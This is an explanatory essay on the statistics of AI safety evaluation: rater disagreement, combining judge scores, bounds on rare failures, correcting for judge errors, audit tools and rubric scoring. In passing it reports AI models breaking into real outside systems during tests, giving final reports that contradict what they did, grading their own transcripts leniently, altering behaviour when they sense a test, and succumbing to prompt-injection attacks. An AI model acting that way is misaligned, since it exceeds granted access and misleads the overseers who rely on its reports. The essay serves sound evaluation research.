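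Oesterling and colleagues compared each demographic group in DICES with the overall majority and found that most groups had their own rules for replies that they considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. They suggest adding these rules to the majority's, so that an objection from any group counts. This would protect minorities from being outvoted, but false alarms would accumulate with every group, as they do across the 16 DICES questions. Their method also allows rules only for calling a reply unsafe, so it can't represent a group that finds the majority too strict, such as speakers of a dialect that other raters mistake for abuse.

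### One standard or many

Aroyo and colleagues argue for keeping disagreement in the data. They use the term "diversity" rather than "bias" for differences among raters, because differences within a population may determine how well a chatbot works for its users. A majority label of "safe" doesn't show whether 4% or 49% of raters objected, or who they were. Keeping the individual votes preserves that information and still lets researchers calculate a majority.

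One argument for a single standard is that a chatbot either sends a reply or doesn't, so the developer must eventually turn raters' votes into a rule. A written policy makes that rule public, and outsiders can check whether the developer followed it. If raters use their own standards instead, the results depend on whom the developer hired. Clear instructions can also save money. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item on a fully specified task worked as well for selecting judges as three per item on an underspecified one.

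But a clear policy can be wrong. If it states that changing the subject is always acceptable, trained raters will approve the Mount Everest reply, and the objection to it will disappear from the data. Agreement will rise without the labels improving, much as Han and Kim's rewritten rubric made AI judges agree more with one another but not more with human experts.

One problem with keeping every vote is that some votes are mistakes. Aroyo and colleagues removed 15% of their American raters and still say that separating sincere beliefs from errors needs more work. Broad categories such as "Asian" or "millennial" are also poor guides to what any one person values.

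When writing the instructions, an evaluator decides whether to ask raters for their own opinions or have them apply a policy. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked AI judges for their "genuine opinion" of how harmful an AI-generated image was, from 0 to 4, in instructions similar to those for human raters. An evaluator can treat an unusual rating as an error only if the raters were asked to apply a policy, and in that case can't present the results as public opinion.

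Ratings under a written policy can support the claim that one chatbot broke the policy in, say, 3% of test conversations and that another broke it more often. They can't show that the first chatbot's other conversations were harmless. Opinions can support the claim that a third of people find a reply harmful, if the raters represent those people. The DICES raters don't represent Americans in general, because the researchers aimed for groups of equal size instead of matching the population. Response sets can support the claim that a reply is harmful on at least one reasonable reading, which may be the information a cautious content filter needs.

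A developer can collect both kinds of rating by having trained raters apply the policy and a broader panel give opinions. If many panel members object to replies that the policy allows, the policy may have a gap. In DICES, when the experts and the majority disagreed, it was mostly because the experts rated a conversation unsafe and the majority rated it safe. A developer with those results would have to find out whether the majority had overlooked real dangers or the experts were too cautious, perhaps by asking both groups to explain their ratings of the same conversations.

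## How separate scores become a headline figure

Even if raters agreed on every reply, an evaluator would still have to combine thousands of ratings into a figure that people can compare. Suppose a judge scores two models from 1 (harmless) to 10 (extremely harmful) on 1,000 transcripts each. Model A scores 2 on 80 transcripts and 1 on the rest. Model B scores 9 on 10 transcripts and 1 on the rest.

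| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Share scoring 2 or more | 8% | 1% |
| Share scoring 5 or more | 0% | 1% |
| Highest score | 2 | 9 |

The means match because 80 replies that are one point too high add as much as ten replies that are eight points too high. Model B looks worse with a cutoff of 5, which counts serious failures, but Model A looks eight times worse with a cutoff of 2, which counts any failure. Both cutoffs are legitimate, but a reader who sees only one of these figures can't work out the others. Publishing the number of transcripts at each score would take ten numbers per model and let readers calculate every row of the table.

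### How many transcripts it takes to see a rare failure

If Model B fails severely in 1% of transcripts, a test of 100 transcripts has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing none of these failures. Model B would then average exactly 1.00 and look safer than Model A.

When a test finds no failures in n independent trials, the true rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a run of n clean trials would happen only 5% of the time:

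(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Finding no failures in 100 transcripts is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, and finding none in 1,000 is consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%. An evaluator needs about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a failure that happens once in 10,000. A service with a million conversations a day would produce about 100 such cases daily.

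The rule assumes that trials are independent, but repeated attempts at one scenario usually aren't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes a test of prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone plants instructions in material that the model reads. Professional attackers made ten attempts in each of 110 web-browsing scenarios. Without extra safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64%) against Fable 5.1 succeeded. Those successes came from only ten scenarios, so the attackers succeeded at least once in 9.1% of scenarios. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, about 26 scenarios would have had at least one success.

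With the safeguards on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded. The upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.27% if all 1,100 attempts are treated as independent, and 2.7% if only the 110 scenarios are. The 2.7% bound is the safer guide to how Fable 5.1 would do in a new scenario.

PersistBench counts an item as a failure if any of three replies fails. This raises its headline rates, as it did in the toxicity tests with 25 completions per prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues report a median failure rate of 53% for bringing up irrelevant memories. A chatbot would reach that figure if each reply had an independent 22% chance of failing. Both numbers are useful, but 22% is closer to the failure rate a user would see in a single reply.

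A rate also depends on its denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought internet access was possible, and found three incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It later searched 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

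Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The lower rate is not reassuring, because fewer than 2% of the 481 million transcripts showed any sign of internet access. All four incidents also came from evaluations built by the same outside partner. A random sample of 100,000 transcripts from the larger pool would have less than a 0.1% chance of including any of them.

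### What judge errors do to a rare behaviour

So far the judge has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that 0.1% of a model's transcripts contain deception, and that the judge catches 80% of those but also flags 1% of the innocent ones. Let t be the true rate, s the share of real cases the judge catches and f the share of innocent transcripts it flags. The equation used earlier for the share of White faces in generated images then becomes

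reported rate = s × t + f × (1 − t)

which gives 0.08% + 0.999%, or about 1.1%. In 100,000 transcripts the judge flags 1,079, of which only 80 are real. False alarms did little damage in the image audits because White faces were so common, but here they make up more than nine tenths of the reported rate.

The judge's errors also hide differences between models. A model that never deceived anyone would get a reported rate of 1.0%, and one that deceived in 0.2% of transcripts would get 1.16%. Using the detection formula from the skin-tone audits, an evaluator would need about 280,000 transcripts from each model to distinguish true rates of 0.1% and 0.2%. With a perfect judge, about 23,000 from each would be enough.

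An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

t = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (1.079% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) recovers the correct 0.1%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. It works badly for very rare behaviour because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the evaluator had seen ten false alarms in 1,000 innocent transcripts, the false-alarm rate f could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected rate could then be as high as 0.7% or fall below zero, which is impossible for a real rate. Estimating f to within 0.05 of a percentage point would take about 150,000 innocent transcripts.

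Uncertainty about s matters less. If the judge had caught 16 of 20 known cases, s could plausibly be between 56% and 94%, but the corrected rate would range only from 0.08% to 0.14%.

As with group labels, the error rates have to be measured on material similar to the test material, since a judge that rarely mislabels customer-service chats may often mislabel a story about a con artist. And f can differ between models, so the errors may not cancel out in a comparison. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, as a grader, is slightly more lenient towards transcripts it is told Claude wrote.

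For rare behaviour, a judge that flags too little is often better than one that flags too much. Suppose a stricter judge catches only 40% of real cases but flags just 0.01% of transcripts without the behaviour. It would report a true rate of 0.1% as 0.05%, but it could distinguish 0.1% from 0.2% with about 69,000 transcripts per model instead of 280,000. Anthropic made this choice for a classifier that flags training episodes only when a model's final report is a clear-cut contradiction of what it did. On a shared set of environments, the classifier flagged 0.18% of episodes from Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% from the older Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is more trustworthy than either rate, since the classifier probably misses many less obvious lies.

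People can also read the flagged transcripts. In the original example, they would confirm 80 cases among the 1,079, which shows that the true rate is at least 0.08%. Finding the 20 cases the judge missed is much harder, because only about one in 5,000 unflagged transcripts contains one.

### Means and cutoffs in Anthropic's audits

In October 2025, Anthropic launched Petri, a free tool for testing how models behave, and it has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evaluator writes seed instructions, each describing a situation to explore, and an auditor model acts out each situation with the model under test. According to Anthropic, the auditor can invent tools, fake their results and roll the conversation back to try something else. A judge model then scores the finished transcript on a set of dimensions such as deception. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*,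 the tool's documentation, says the judge's explanations link to the messages behind each conclusion, so a person can check them.

According to *Petri*, an unofficial summary, Anthropic used Petri 2.0 to test Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, on 362 scenarios. Three models from different companies scored each transcript, and Anthropic averaged the scores across all investigations and judges. Using models from several companies limits the effect of any one judge's favouritism. But on a 1-to-10 scale, scores of 10, 1 and 1 have the same average as three scores of 4. The judge that gave the 10 may have found something terrible that the others missed, or it may have made a mistake, but the average doesn't show that the transcript needs checking.

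The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a similar but larger in-house audit. Auditor models ran about 4,100 investigations per model, based on about 2,100 scenarios, and Claude Mythos 5 scored the results on several dozen dimensions, with a maximum score of 10. For each dimension, Anthropic charts the mean over all investigations with a 95% confidence interval and applies no cutoff. According to the captions, a lower number means "a lower rate or severity" of the behaviour. As with Models A and B, a reader therefore can't tell whether a model with a higher mean misbehaves more often or more seriously.

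This matters most when scores are close to the bottom of the scale. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, another unofficial summary, reports that Mythos Preview's mean for cooperation with misuse is about 1.05 on a scale from 1 to 10. In an audit of 4,100 investigations, that mean could come from 205 transcripts that scored 2 or from 23 that scored 10, with the rest scoring 1. For some of its newer results, Anthropic notes that very low scores in categories such as cooperation with misuse mostly reflect a model's willingness to give slight help, which readers could not have worked out from the means.

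The audit's breadth dilutes the scores further. The judge rates every transcript on nearly every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. Suppose only 2% of the scenarios give a model a chance to help with fraud. A model that averages 4 on those scenarios and 1 elsewhere gets an overall mean of 1.06, and a model that averages 2 on them gets 1.02. The 0.04 difference looks trivial, although the first model is much more helpful to fraudsters. Anthropic says that the absolute values are hard to interpret for this reason and that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. Also reporting the mean over the relevant scenarios would make the comparison clearer.

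The confidence intervals don't cover situations that the scenarios leave out. Anthropic lists several, including very long tasks, work alongside other AI agents and conversations in languages other than English. It also acknowledges that outside evaluators, rather than its own evaluations, caught the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. It says some behaviours are so rare that "no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well". The rule of 3/n supports that view, since even 4,100 clean investigations would leave room for a rate of about one in 1,400, and that bound applies only to conversations like the ones in the audit.

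Anthropic does use a cutoff in its system card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, which measures how often a model internally treats a situation as a test and lets that affect its choices. An investigator model with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript, and a judge gives it a score from 1 to 10. The card reports the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, which was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1 (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

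This cutoff has a clear meaning because the instructions define 6 as the point where the evidence connects the awareness to a concrete action. Scores from 2 to 5 cover weak evidence, or awareness with no visible effect. The share is therefore easier to interpret than a mean such as 4.7. But it would not change if every transcript that now scores 2 scored 5 instead. It also doesn't show what the awareness led the model to do. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate the direction or size of the effect, so a reader can't tell whether the model would behave worse outside a test, or by how much.

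### HealthBench's 48,562 yes-or-no criteria

An evaluator can ask a judge many small questions instead of asking for one number. OpenAI did this in HealthBench, released in May 2025, which tests how models behave in 5,000 conversations about health. Anthropic still reported results on it in September 2026. Physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria for the replies, such as whether a reply tells the user to seek emergency care. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring rubrics, calls criteria like these atomic, because the judge decides whether a reply meets each one rather than how fully.

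Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative values for things a reply shouldn't do. An AI judge decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is

score = points earned / highest possible points

OpenAI then averages the scores over all conversations and reports the result on a scale from 0 to 1, with no cutoff for a dangerous reply.

A yes-or-no judgment is the coarsest possible scale, but a large number of them can reveal small differences. Suppose a model meets 60% of the criteria. The standard error of its score would be 49 percentage points with one criterion and 0.2 points with 57,237 independent judgments. One later study gives 57,237 as the number of criteria in HealthBench, probably because it counts a criterion once for each conversation it applies to. The real standard error is larger, since a reply that misses the seriousness of a symptom will fail several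 related criteria at once.

A dangerous reply can still earn the same total as a safer one. If a user has chest pain, a rubric might give 10 points for advising them to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about each of two other symptoms. A reply that only recommends the ambulance would score 50%, and so would a reply that asks both questions but never mentions an ambulance. OpenAI also calculates a model's worst score over several replies to the same conversation, which exposes models that are only sometimes good. That measure wouldn't distinguish these two replies, because their scores are equal. To distinguish them, an evaluator has to report the share of replies that fail the most important criteria.

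Adding criteria doesn't correct for a judge that is too lenient either. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with human labels on a set of legal tasks. Humans marked criteria as met 47.1% of the time, while the AI judges did so 55.6% to 62.9% of the time. With thousands of criteria, a score from those judges would be very precise but still 8.5 to 15.8 points too high.

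### Placing texts and models on one scale

A simple count treats all criteria alike, but some are harder to meet than others. For example, annotators might answer three yes-or-no questions about an online comment: does it insult a group, does it describe the group as less than human, and does it call for violence against the group? Most comments that call for violence would also get a yes to the other two questions. The three answers together can therefore sort comments into four levels of severity, although each question has only two possible answers. If the three questions meant almost the same thing, they would distinguish little more than two levels.

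Item response models turn this idea into a measurement. Educational testers developed them to compare students who had answered questions of different difficulty. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, applied one to hate speech. About 11,000 American crowdworkers answered a set of questions about 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, covering matters such as insult, dehumanisation and violence. For a yes-or-no question, the model has the form

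log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b − r

where P is the probability that the rater answers yes, θ is how hateful the comment is, b is how extreme a comment must be to get a yes on that question, and r is how reluctant that rater is to say yes. The real questions had graded answers, which adds a term for each step.

If θ is 1 and both b and r are zero, P is 73%. For a more reluctant rater, with r equal to 1, P is 50%. The model estimates all these values together, so a comment doesn't get a lower score just because its raters were lenient. This turns coarse answers into a continuous scale whose steps are meant to be equal, unlike those on a 1-to-5 harm rating.

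The adjustment removes only a rater's general strictness, whether that strictness comes from careless use of the scale or a considered view about harm. If nearly all raters read a dialect as hostile, the model will count that as hostility in the comments themselves and give them a higher θ.

Chen and colleagues use the same family of models to score AI systems. Their basic equation is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

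Here P is the probability that a system meets a criterion, θ is the system's overall level, b is the criterion's difficulty, and a is how sharply the criterion separates stronger systems from weaker ones. When θ equals b, P is 50%. When θ is one unit above b, P is 73% if a is 1 and 88% if a is 2.

The equation also shows which criteria are worth asking about. The information that a criterion provides about a system is

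I = a² × P × (1 − P)

and the standard error of θ is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A criterion that a system has an even chance of meeting provides 0.25 when a is 1. A criterion four units too hard provides about 0.018, so it takes 14 of those to match the first. Sixteen well-placed criteria give a standard error of 0.5, and it takes 64 to halve that.

On one set of financial tasks, Chen and colleagues needed 49 criteria to closely reproduce a ranking of 15 systems (a rank correlation of 0.95), compared with 131 when they picked criteria at random. The reference ranking came from the same collection of criteria and the same AI judges, so the result shows that a short test can replace a long one, but not that either test ranks the systems correctly.

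They also removed criteria on which AI judges often disagreed. On the legal tasks, this raised the judges' agreement with human labels from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. Some of that gain probably comes from keeping the easier criteria. At the strictest setting, the filter kept 286 of 624 criteria in one group of financial tasks. Some of the criteria it removed may concern something important, even if judges find them hard to apply.

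In five of the six sets of responses, a simpler version of the equation, in which every criterion has the same value of a, did better on standard tests. Most of the sets include only 6 to 15 systems, so they provide little evidence that one criterion separates systems more sharply than another.

A more serious limit is the assumption that a single underlying dimension explains most of the pattern in the answers. This is reasonable for arithmetic tests, where a student who can do long division can usually add, but it may fail for safety. Suppose a test has ten equally difficult criteria about weapons and ten about flattery. One chatbot meets all the weapons criteria and none of the others, and a second does the reverse. The simpler version of the model depends only on the total, so both get the same θ, although someone choosing between them would not consider them equally safe. Chen and colleagues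 list the assumption but leave to future work the main test of whether several dimensions would fit better. An evaluator can avoid the worst of the problem by fitting separate scales for separate behaviours.

Selecting criteria by how much information they provide can also miss rare, severe failures. If every system refuses to help build a bomb, that criterion can't help rank them, so the method gives it an information value of zero and leaves it out. This is efficient for a leaderboard, but a safety test should keep the criterion and report it separately. Otherwise, the first system that does help build a bomb will get the same score as if it had refused.
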